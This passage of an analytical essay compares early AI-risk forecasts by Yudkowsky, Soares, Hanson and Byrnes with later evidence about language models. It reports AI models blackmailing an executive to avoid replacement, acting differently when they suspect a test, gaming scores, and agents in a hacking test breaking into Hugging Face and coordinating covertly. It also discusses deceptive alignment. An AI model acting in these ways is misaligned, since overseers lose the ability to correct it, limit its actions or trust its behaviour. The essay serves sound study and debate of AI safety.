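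Barnett answered that he had never claimed otherwise, and his post had in fact explicitly rejected the idea that MIRI expected an AI that couldn't understand people. Yudkowsky was mostly answering an argument he had heard from others, but his reply is still relevant to Barnett's actual claim, because a verdict that people can consult is useful only if it guides the machine they want to control.

One participant restated the disagreement in terms of information. If values take a long description, an AI has to adopt a long goal without serious errors, but perhaps the goal can now be as short as "ask the language model what is good, and do that." A defender of MIRI objected that an instruction to "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Another participant replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about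 the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system and share all its knowledge. That answers the telephone example well, but a planner seeking high ratings from the model would still look for outcomes the model wrongly approves of, and a more powerful planner would be better at finding them.

### Why caring might be harder than knowing

Rob Bensinger of MIRI expected good predictions to come more easily than good aims. Reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, he wrote, because an AI that reasons badly about chemistry will probably reason badly about economics too, and training will correct both. Caring about people, by contrast, doesn't make an AI better at chemistry. An AI that secretly wanted to calculate digits of pi could work out what its developers wanted instead, and do it for as long as doing so served its own goal. Training would then reward it exactly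 as it would reward an AI with the intended goal.

A critic pointed out that developers decide what training penalises. If half the training examples reward good conduct, training penalises misconduct just as it penalises errors of fact. Training can also become more detailed over time, so a model that has learned not to lie can later learn when a lie would be justified. This is a strong reply about the model's behaviour in training, but it doesn't address the AI that behaves well for the wrong reason, because both AIs in Bensinger's example would pass every one of those tests.

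Another participant thought that how easy the intended goal is to describe mattered only in comparison with its rivals. Suppose training favours the goal with the shortest description, given what the model already knows, and each extra bit halves the odds. If the intended goal takes 100 bits and a harmful one that produces the same behaviour takes 90, training favours the harmful goal by 2^10, or about a thousand to one. If a model with better knowledge of the world can express the same two goals in 20 bits and 10, the intended goal is far easier to describe, but the odds against it are still about a thousand to one because the gap is still 10 bits.

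These figures are invented. Nobody knows how to measure the real ones, which could just as well favour the intended goal. The example still shows why a language model's good understanding of human values isn't by itself evidence that training will give it those values, since it also understands many other things well.

Some participants doubted that prediction and preference are so easy to separate in a language model. The model acts by producing text, so if it predicts that a helpful assistant would give a certain answer, it has also given that answer. One of Yudkowsky's sympathisers went further and accepted that current models care about people's preferences. This person still questioned whether powerful AIs would care robustly, with no competing aims, in unfamiliar situations and when working much harder towards a goal. They said it would be encouraging if developers could, without separate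 filters, make models that nobody can talk out of their rules. This position is more useful than the claim that models only predict, because it includes something people can test.

### What the older texts claimed

Yudkowsky's account of what MIRI used to believe has good support. MIRI wrote in its 2017 technical agenda that a system clever enough to work out its makers' intentions would not necessarily adopt them. Similarly, people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraception anyway. MIRI was therefore distinguishing between understanding people's intentions and sharing them years before GPT-4.

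Barnett's account also has good support. In the same agenda, MIRI called writing out people's full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks", and proposed that AIs learn values from examples, much as programs learn to recognise cats. In a 2016 paper on value learning, Soares wrote that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

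In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He said the critical work was mostly in designing a good way for machines to learn values and properly connecting the planner to the result. A listener would have concluded that both were serious problems.

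Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* can be read as a claim about how much information human values contain or as a warning about giving instructions to an AI. In the essay, you ask a wish-granting device to get your mother away from the centre of a burning building, and it throws her out, killing her. Yudkowsky wrote that a description of all the judgements you would make is finite but not small, and he now says he was making the claim about human values. That was certainly one of his points, but the mother dies because the wish left something out, so many readers reasonably took the essay as a warning.

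The older texts also assumed that programmers would have to set a seed AI's goal at the start, before they or the AI fully understood human values. In *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, Bensinger argued that people couldn't wait for a superintelligence to understand those values and then tell it to adopt them. By the time the AI was clever enough to see what its programmers had meant, it would already be pursuing what they had written, and an instruction to switch to better values later would itself need to be in code.

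Language model developers work in the opposite order. They first train the network on text, from which it learns about promises, cruelty and kindness, and then train it to behave in certain ways, so they can refer to concepts it already has. This is the clearest case in which the argument for danger depended on the route to AGI, and Barnett was right that his opponents should have acknowledged this more readily.

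MIRI's writers probably made this assumption because they expected machines to master language very late. In 2010 someone wrote to Yudkowsky that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder" than understanding an English sentence, and he praised the line. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 does this early. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had also expected language mastery to come late.

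How much this should reduce the estimated danger depends on how much of the difficulty lay in specifying a good goal. Soares has written that he long thought most of the problem was getting a powerful AI to pursue any chosen goal at all. Suppose someone with that view had given people a 50% chance of specifying a good goal and a 20% chance of getting an AI to adopt it, for a 10% chance of success. If specification is now certain to succeed, the chance of success doubles to 20%, but the danger falls only from 90% to 80%. Soares can fairly call that a modest change, although his 2017 talk doesn't suggest that he considered the second part so much harder than the first at the time.

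Soares also disputed how much of the specification problem GPT-4 had solved. He said the hard part had always been finding concepts that would still be good targets when something much more powerful than a person pursued them, rather than knowing that you should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. Barnett thought this standard demanded better moral judgement from an AI than people have. He quoted Yudkowsky, who had said he was asking only for an AI that would not kill literally everyone, not for perfect alignment. Both could be right, because even a modest standard may be hard to meet if a powerful planner is searching for every flaw in the concept it was given.

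### The argument that growing AI makes it harder to direct

Yudkowsky now argues that this route has made things worse. In a 2023 discussion, which Aaronson published as a transcript titled *Will AI Destroy Us?*, Yudkowsky said that AIs are "grown more than built" and that nobody can decode the result. In *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Soares write that there will be no simple relationship between what the developers want, what they train the AI to do, the motives it develops, and how it acts on those motives once it has more power. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but left them with other desires, such as a taste for ice cream.

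Yudkowsky made part of this argument in 2008, when he warned that neural networks were too opaque to make safe easily. But much of what he wrote then about badly chosen goals applied to programs whose makers could write the goal down, so the book's main example of how things go wrong is new.

Collier thinks the change of argument is suspicious. She says that in 2006 Yudkowsky expected people to craft AIs and still concluded that their values would be alien, because the values of a system that rapidly improved itself would change suddenly and drastically. If he still believes that, how people build the earlier systems hardly matters. She concludes that he and Soares are "persistently unable to update their priors", meaning their starting beliefs, and that they use facts about current AI when those facts help their case and fall back on pure theory when they don't.

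Her description of the older view is too simple. Yudkowsky hoped that his Friendly AI would keep its values, so he didn't think a designed AI was bound to lose them. A MIRI employee gave the more natural reading in reply to people who had quoted the review. On this account, Yudkowsky argued that alignment would be hard even if people built an AI from parts they thoroughly understood, and growing one makes it harder still.

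Yudkowsky had already made a similar point in a comment on Barnett's post. He called the success of deep learning "a huge update against alignment success" because the networks are so opaque. He also granted that language models were a small update in favour, since people might be able to make human sentences an essential part of how an AI thinks. So Collier is wrong if she means that the new route has not affected his estimate at all. But he gave no numbers, and since he was already very pessimistic, we can't tell from his conclusions how much his estimate changed.

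Her complaint about the book is more convincing. It spends several pages on objections such as whether humans might be useful to an AI or make good pets, and she points out that people had raised all of these by 2008. The essay *Contra Collier on IABIED* agrees with her that details matter, but prefers other critical reviewers who, in its author's view, still addressed the larger argument. Yarrow Bouchard, who had quoted the review with approval, found the old Facebook comments in January 2026 and said that the recollection about Yudkowsky and symbolic AI was wrong in important details, so it should no longer count as evidence.

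The comparison with evolution is the weakest part of the argument about growing AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay for Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out that evolution can change an animal's behaviour only through its genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network directly, which they think is more like how a person learns from a culture. Someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too.

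This is a good reason to expect trained networks to resemble their training more closely than animals resemble evolution's "goal". But the example of the moneylender is less reassuring than they suggest. A child learns with a human brain, which has social instincts that no language model inherits, and people who absorb their culture's rules still sometimes drop them after gaining power. In Anthropic's experiment with cheating, a model also learned something much broader than the behaviour its training had rewarded.

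Evidence that language models are humanlike may matter less for safety than Barnett and colleagues suppose, and evidence that they are strange may matter less than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that people mostly need AIs that reject opportunities to go rogue, and that an AI could do this without sharing our long-term aims or thinking much as we do. This is still a demanding standard, because the AI would have to refuse every dangerous opportunity it actually met. One reader of the Mechanize essay argued that even a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish motives could be a disaster.

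### Whether people can learn from weaker systems

In the 2023 discussion, Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, said that AI safety had become an empirical subject because researchers could now study powerful systems, try to fix their faults and see whether the fixes worked. He hoped some of this knowledge would carry over to more dangerous systems. Yudkowsky answered that researchers were solving the small problems because they couldn't solve the large ones, and that their solutions would not scale.

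This is because, according to his book with Soares, engineers can test their ideas only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction. The ideas have to work on the first attempt once the AI is strong enough that it would succeed if it tried.

Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range between powerless and all-powerful. In their view, Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, because nobody could easily shut it down but it can't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through the same range, giving people time to notice and correct problems. As evidence, they cite the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5. They say OpenAI never found a general solution to alignment, but its models became far more controllable as it released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

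Collier thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares must assume a sudden jump in AI ability to justify their claim that people get only one attempt, and she criticizes them for barely defending that assumption. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on it. He has a point, because people could slowly approach the moment when they must rely on a stronger system and still have only one chance to be right about it. In an appendix, he and Soares compare AIs to dragons that someone tries to enslave, where the speed of the dragons' growth matters little if they all turn on their owner as adults.

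Gradual progress matters a great deal if early AI systems already show how later ones will behave. Developers who have studied several generations of systems, and learned which ones cause harm and why, are in a much better position than developers whose first system is already highly capable. Gradual progress therefore weakens the risk argument without refuting it. People need to know whether the faults of weaker systems are visible and whether the fixes still work in stronger ones.

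### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In their appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list AI behaviour that they think fits their theory of "alien drives". Their examples include models blackmailing people in tests, cheating on programming tasks and encouraging users' delusions, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is distinctly human. They add that it is rare, and that a theory which makes predictions only about future superintelligence can't be tested.

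They are right that the list is poor evidence for alien drives. But it isn't good evidence for human drives either, because a system can learn how to blackmail from human stories and still do it for an aim that no human has.

The blackmail result comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025 Anthropic study that gave 16 models from several companies access to a fictional firm's email. In the best-known version, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect themselves or their goals.

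This is what Omohundro's argument predicts, and it happened in systems trained on human text. It doesn't show that the models had a lasting desire to survive, because stories about threatened machines fighting back are common and the models may have been continuing one. In a further test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, compared with about 7% where it wrote that this was probably a test. If stronger models are better at recognising tests, they could look safer in testing than they are.

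A much larger incident, involving real companies, followed in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An August investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

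Barnett wrote in 2023 that he did not expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically on tasks like filling the cauldron. The attack looks like a failure of that type, because the agents pursued a score far beyond anything their developers wanted. The agents probably didn't misunderstand English, and they could very likely have answered correctly if asked whether OpenAI wanted them to attack another company. In that respect, the incident supports Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing what people want and acting on it. It also weakens the argument that only hand-written goals lead to such behaviour.

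The attack is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do. The agents were in a hacking test, so their task already encouraged them to break into systems, and the attack was apparently meant to get information about the scoring, not power for its own sake. People also discovered and investigated the attack. Someone who expects to correct AI step by step can cite this as support, although a more capable group of agents might have hidden what it was doing.

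Reuters reported in September 2026, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. The company found a fault and held the product back, which is how Barnett and colleagues say safety should work. But the fault appeared in one of the most advanced models after years of patching earlier ones, so greater ability and more practice had not eliminated it. We can't tell from the decision whether the same tests would catch a model that recognised them and behaved well until they ended.

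Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, which it released the same month, rated the risk from misalignment as "low". This is among the better evidence for the optimists. Anthropic has an obvious conflict of interest in judging its own product, but it also has access to the model that outsiders lack. The rating applies to one model at its present level of ability. The risk might be low because the model has good aims or because it can't yet do much harm with bad ones, and only the first reason would be encouraging about a more powerful successor.

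In August 2026 Anthropic also reported that automated researchers, AI systems that do research themselves, had reduced alignment failures in other models. If this continues to work, safety research could speed up along with the rest of AI development, which nobody planning to design a seed AI by hand could have counted on. The result is encouraging for failures that people can already recognise and count. The work would be harder for systems smarter than people, because the automated researchers would need to find failures nobody has thought to measure, and people would have to judge whether they had fixed them.

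Even many results like these may not settle the main disagreement. In a discussion of the Mechanize essay, one defender of Yudkowsky argued that the charge of being untestable applies to both sides. The pessimists have made predictions that distinguish them from people who thought AGI was impossible or would remain a passive tool. But they have made few that distinguish them from optimists who also expect capable agents but think things will turn out well, and those optimists have made equally few. That is fair, but the lack of such predictions is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of disaster, than for someone who thinks the outcome could go either way.

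## Is it too early to say that the early writers got the route wrong?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models, and much of it would matter less if some other kind of AI reached superintelligence first. Nobody has built AGI yet, so an early writer can still say the question is open. Hanson says this about emulations, and Yudkowsky's 2023 guess of zero to two more breakthroughs is compatible with that view. Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AI safe, makes the most detailed case that language models won't reach AGI.

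### A learning method nobody has found

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) sets a high bar for AGI. People can found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without help from any wiser species, so an AGI should be able to do it without help from people. Byrnes doesn't think language models will ever manage this, whatever further training or software they are given, but he doesn't argue for that belief in the post.

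Byrnes does argue that a better method exists. In his view, the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs more or less one learning algorithm and starts out knowing almost nothing. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with this design invented farming, science and computers, which had no obvious connection to life on the African savannah. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and researchers have yet to find.

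The brain proves that something can learn this way, but it is weaker evidence that the method is simple or that people will find it before they reach AGI by a clumsier one.

Byrnes guesses that once somebody knows the method, one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so his estimate is roughly 2 × 10^22. He bases this on his views about what the brain computes, which he defends elsewhere. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence, and governments would gain little by monitoring large data centres.

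Byrnes also expects the change to be sudden. He thinks getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, the same step takes millions of person-years. Language models gain human abilities quickly by imitating text, but it is unclear how they would get far beyond what people already know. A brain-like learner would have to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. That is hard, but Byrnes thinks whatever got it to human level would soon take it further. The whole change might take two years at most, and early versions would be so much less useful than language models that hardly anyone would notice them.

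Byrnes's scenario is close to what Yudkowsky expected in 2008. Both involve a small group, modest hardware and an unprepared world. Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes thinks AI could improve this suddenly without rewriting itself. He says that by the time an AI is good enough at AI research to rewrite itself, it will already be good at everything else.

### Why the older danger would return

*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) accepts that language models mostly seem nice and that this is some evidence about what they are like. Byrnes attributes their apparent niceness to imitation. A language model that reads what someone wrote learns to write the same thing in the same situation. By contrast, a person who sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream learns that queueing gets you ice cream, but joins the queue only if they want some. Most people also have social instincts that make them want to fit in. A brain-like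 AI without those instincts would learn a great deal about people but have no reason to care about them.

Byrnes made up figures to show how much of language models' ability comes from imitation. Suppose a model's chance of proving a difficult theorem is 10^-50 before training, 0.1% after it learns to predict text, and 30% after all its later training. Learning to predict text improved its chances by 47 orders of magnitude, and the later training improved them by about two and a half. But counting orders of magnitude understates the later training, because going from one success in a thousand attempts to almost one in three may turn a model of little use into a very useful one.

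A brain-like AI would get its aims from a reward function, a rule that scores what it does. Programmers have to write that rule in code, so Byrnes expects the return of an old problem, badly specified goals. One earlier program, for example, learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. Barnett's reply, that developers can now refer to concepts a model has learned from text, would help less here. Developers could have a language model do the scoring, but the new AI might then learn to avoid being caught lying instead of learning to be honest.

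*Foom & Doom 2* is still less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about whether researchers can solve the problem. Byrnes himself is trying to work out a reward function that would give an AI something like human social instincts.

He extended the argument to language models in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026). An AI that does something impressive must have some way of finding the right actions, and he thinks only two ways work: imitating people, or searching for actions that achieve its goal, which he calls consequentialism. He doesn't think imitation can produce superintelligence, so he expects that either some other method will produce it or somebody will change language models until they rely on consequentialism. In both cases he expects an AI that lies, cheats and steals whenever this helps it, unless researchers first discover how to prevent that.

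So Byrnes could be right about the danger even if he is wrong about the route. The weakest step in his argument is from consequentialism to ruthlessness, because people also pursue outcomes and most aren't ruthless. One commenter asked, in effect, why a model that had learned from people couldn't keep something like their social instincts as it got better at pursuing goals.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which someone seals millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opens it after the equivalent of thousands of years. To make the kind of progress humans have made, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks it would have to depend on results. Over the centuries, what they had learned from human text would matter less. That is plausible over thousands of years, but a superintelligence could arrive long before the human influence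 had faded. The commenter still thought that developers would probably make such models ruthless by accident.

### Whether a new method would arrive suddenly

In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader argued that a weak version of any new method would come first. Companies would combine it with language models and run it in the data centres they already have, so progress might continue without a sharp break. The reader expected somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A simple core also doesn't guarantee fast development. The reader thought a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but researchers still took many years to get this far.

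The reader also used Byrnes's own example of AlphaZero. Programs like it seem to gain about 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill at Go with each tenfold increase in computing power. A skilled player might be 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5, a gap of 5.5. The reader estimated that closing that gap would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing power. For AIs that match top human experts, the reader expected a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held across the whole gap, closing it would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or nearly 40,000, times as much computing power.

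Byrnes asked what could hold a new method back once it was impressive, and said he couldn't think of anything. A reader suggested inefficiency, since the first working version might need a thousand times as much computing power as a brain, and closing that gap would take time. This is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would appear almost without warning, but it doesn't count against the claim that a new method is coming.

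Language models might also find the new method themselves. Byrnes doubts it, and expects them to help only as other research software does. Another reader of *Foom & Doom 1* replied that language models are the only reason people expect AGI very soon. They would presumably have to surpass human researchers before they could invent a better method. If they can't, the reader saw no compelling reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years, since neuroscience is already an old field.

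If a language model invented its own successor, the early writers could correctly say that something else had reached superintelligence. But people would already have built a machine capable of major original research by a route these writers hadn't expected.

### How new the method would have to be

Scott Alexander treats this question as a matter of degree in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026). He pictures AI methods as a family tree and asks how far back AGI and language models would share an ancestor. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Well-known sceptics such as Yann LeCun mostly think the field went wrong later, with the transformer. On this view, even a new method would be fairly closely related to the present one. That does little to support Yudkowsky's earlier view, because in 2008 he doubted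 neural networks in general. Byrnes also classes his brain-like learner as machine learning, and says he does not mean brain emulation.

Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects an equally important advance in about nine more. In the usual version of the rule, the chance that the advance still hasn't come after *t* years is 9/(9 + *t*), which gives a 25% chance that it comes within three years. Deep learning is about sixteen years old, so the same calculation gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within a little over five years. But an equally important advance might not be the one AGI needs.

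Alexander also expects companies to keep scaling language models for as long as it works. If it stops working, he thinks they will try researchers' existing alternatives, find one that works, and continue to progress at about the same rate. Byrnes expects a sudden jump instead. Both writers agree that the need for a new method is no reason to stop worrying about AGI.

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that he didn't think a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", because the models generalise far worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than a gifted student who practised for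 100. He thought a system that learned as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

The Decoder (2025) reports that Sutskever later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. He knows the subject unusually well, but he also runs a company that has raised $3 billion to try a different approach, and he declined to describe his ideas. He thinks the missing piece is a principle of machine learning, so his view doesn't support the idea of a seed AI.

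### What changed in 2026

Sutskever and Byrnes made these arguments before this summer's results. ARC-AGI-3, one of the hardest tests for AI, puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.5%. In September the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on its standard setup. Astra scored 99.9% on a second setup that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, but the lower figure is the fair comparison. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

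Progress in math has been just as fast. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, which runs the test, had corrected the problems and cut their number from 50 to 43. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI says the others could contain errors. These results make it harder to argue that language models can't get beyond what people already know, at least where a computer can check the answer.

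The evidence on AI research is more mixed. OpenAI said in September that it had a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, with people still setting the priorities. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully. Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, but people supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind that figure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

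These results make an early stall less likely, though they don't show that language models will reach AGI. Suppose someone began 2026 giving language models an even chance of reaching AGI first, and considers results like these twice as likely if they will than if they won't. That person should now put the chance at two in three. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how people can change their minds about the route before AGI arrives.

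Byrnes could accept these results without becoming less worried. He wrote in 2025 that people should worry more about language models if reinforcement learning came to matter more than imitation. But as such models improve, there is less reason to expect a different method to overtake them.

### What would settle it

To settle the question, people would have to agree that AGI had arrived and on what had produced it. Byrnes's test of a billion-dollar company would help show whether it had arrived, because success would be hard to fake. The test is stricter than many definitions of AGI, since very few people could pass it. To find out what had produced AGI, developers could try to build the same system without human text. If they failed, language models would deserve much of the credit, even if the system also needed new ideas. Success would mean that a different method would have been enough.

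The answer would affect the early forecasts differently:

| What reaches AGI first | People need a theory of intelligence first (Yudkowsky, 2008) | More layers won't be enough (Yudkowsky, 2021) | Emulations come first (Hanson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model with more training but no major new idea | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A language model plus one or more breakthroughs | Wrong, unless a breakthrough explains how the system thinks | Right | Wrong |
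| A brain-like learner | Partly right, since people had to find a missing insight, though they may not understand the trained system | Right | Wrong |
| A seed AI designed by hand | Right | Right | Wrong |
| A brain emulation | Not a test, since he allowed that copying a brain could work without one | Right | Right |

It is too early to know the final result, but neural networks have already done a lot without a theory of intelligence, and no later discovery can change that. If Byrnes is right, Yudkowsky will deserve credit only for thinking that an important insight was missing.

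Byrnes put superintelligence "probably" 5 to 25 years away (2030 to 2050, counting from 2025), though he added that it could take longer. Sutskever's range is 2030 to 2045. Yudkowsky gave no date for his remaining breakthroughs. Until AGI arrives, anyone can say that a different method will produce it first, however much language models improve. A defence of the early forecasts can be tested only if it includes a date or a task that language models will still fail at.

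## Did their contemporaries and critics predict the route any better?

Even before AGI arrives, people can compare the early writers with one another and with their contemporaries. Gwern defended Yudkowsky by saying that nearly everyone had underestimated neural networks, and has also asked whether the people who ignored them were wrong or just unlucky. If nobody could have done better in 2008, a writer's failure to predict the route is weak evidence of poor judgement.

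Hans Moravec in 1998 and Shane Legg in 2009 both came closer to describing today's route than Yudkowsky or Hanson did, though neither predicted that the leading systems would learn mainly from human text. Yudkowsky and Hanson were much closer to each other in accuracy, and who did better depends on which of their claims one counts.

### Scoring the 2008 debate

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn reread Yudkowsky and Hanson's debate over "foom" to see whose predictions had held up. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI that becomes far smarter than everything else within weeks or hours. To avoid picking examples that suited one side, 1a3orn used only the 700-page book of the debate, which includes a second round held in person in 2011 and later summaries by both men. 1a3orn kept the claims on which strong evidence had since come in, mostly ones that the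 book repeats, and asked of each whether later events would have surprised a believer in Hanson's view more than a believer in Yudkowsky's.

| Claim (Yudkowsky for, Hanson against) | Who was closer, according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|
| The hand-built knowledge base Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before brain emulations | Yudkowsky, but this is weak evidence |
| AIs won't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
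| Improvements to one AI project won't help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
| Human knowledge matters little if the design is right | Too unclear to call |
| A few big insights will be enough | Hanson, on the most natural reading |

Cyc is a huge database of facts entered by hand in a form that a program can reason with. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, had concluded that AIs learned slowly because they had so little knowledge. Hanson found this persuasive in 2008 and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky suggested replacing every English word in an AI's database with a random string and seeing what the AI could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but he thought the test would show that Cyc had no knowledge of the real world. By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content or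 the wrong kind, and today's systems don't need it.

Lenat was more accurate about what AI needed, an enormous amount of human knowledge, than about how it would get it. Language models became capable partly by absorbing that knowledge from text, whereas Lenat had expected people to type in a great many facts before a program could read and learn for itself.

Hanson thought ems only marginally more likely than AI to come first, so AI coming first would count only slightly against him. Suppose, to use invented figures, that he gave ems a 55% chance and Yudkowsky gave them 20%. If AI comes first, Yudkowsky will have given that outcome 80% and Hanson 45%, a ratio of less than two to one.

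Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed much more sharply about computing power. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". The following year AlexNet, a neural network, won an image recognition contest by almost 11 percentage points. Its makers used methods others had invented but ran them on graphics processors, so the network could be far larger than before. From then until 2020, the computing power developers used in training doubled about every six months.

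1a3orn found the question of human knowledge harder to judge. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky cited this as evidence that people's accumulated skill counted for little. Hanson replied that it was very weak evidence, because he had always expected narrow tools to make quick progress without such knowledge. DeepMind's later StarCraft program needed human games to get started, and GPT-4 learned from a large fraction of everything people have written. Newer models owe more to trial and error, so both men still have some evidence for their views.

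Yudkowsky estimated that AGI would need about ten big insights, and at one point only one or two. Hanson expected thousands of small ones. 1a3orn sided with Hanson, partly because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in many small ways. But 1a3orn thought Yudkowsky's prediction looked better than Hanson's if Yudkowsky meant that a simple design would be enough.

1a3orn judged that Hanson had done a little better overall, and thought a reasonable person could call the result anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. But the overall score is a poor guide to who better predicted the route to AGI. Two of Hanson's wins were on closely related questions about the sharing of knowledge and improvements, which matter mainly for whether one AI could pull ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky won two of the three clear verdicts about how people would build AI, both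 on methods that would fail or fall behind. Hanson won the third, on what the successful method would need.

### Objections to the score

One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought 1a3orn had misread Hanson and been too generous to him. Hanson admired Cyc because he expected each skill to require its own engineering and a great deal of integrated knowledge. The commenter argued that he should therefore have expected a simple design with lots of computing power to fail. 1a3orn replied that this already counted against Hanson in the verdict on Cyc, and that it might earn Yudkowsky another point on the question of human knowledge.

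The passage in which Hanson praised old methods supports the commenter. He went on to say that recent successes came from combining many small contributions, citing Watson, the IBM program that had won a television quiz show. So he was right that hardware would make old methods work, but he doesn't seem to have had one large neural network in mind.

Others thought 1a3orn had undervalued algorithms. One commenter compared sending modern chips back to 2008 with sending the key research papers. They argued that the papers would have let people build something like a small GPT within about a year on the hardware of the time, whereas people with only the chips might still have needed many years to reach GPT-3. They concluded that researchers' time and ideas had been the real limit. 1a3orn would also have preferred the papers, but asked for one important success that had not used a great deal of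 computing power.

1a3orn also gave figures for 2012 to 2020. OpenAI estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44. Over the same period, the computation in a typical large training run grew more than 10,000-fold, mostly because developers spent more. Together, these give a 440,000-fold gain, with computing power accounting for about 70% of it on a logarithmic scale. One commenter thought even the factor of 44 overstated the contribution of algorithms, because it measures progress on a single task. Others cited estimates that algorithms and computing power contributed about equally to progress in image recognition.

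Hanson was closer than Yudkowsky on any of these estimates, because Yudkowsky had said that algorithms would matter much more than hardware. In 2021 Yudkowsky attributed the heavy use of computing power to the limits of the researchers, not to a basic fact about computer science. If Byrnes is right that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI, Yudkowsky will have been right about what was possible, but still wrong about how people would make progress in the meantime.

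Some commenters sided with Yudkowsky on sharing knowledge, because companies usually train each new language model from scratch and two finished models can't simply swap what they know. Others replied that researchers had joined a vision network to a language model with a very simple connecting layer, and that hobbyists were training small models on GPT-4's answers. Both descriptions are accurate. Which side they support depends on whether "sharing" means that AIs exchange knowledge directly or that people reuse one AI's abilities in another.

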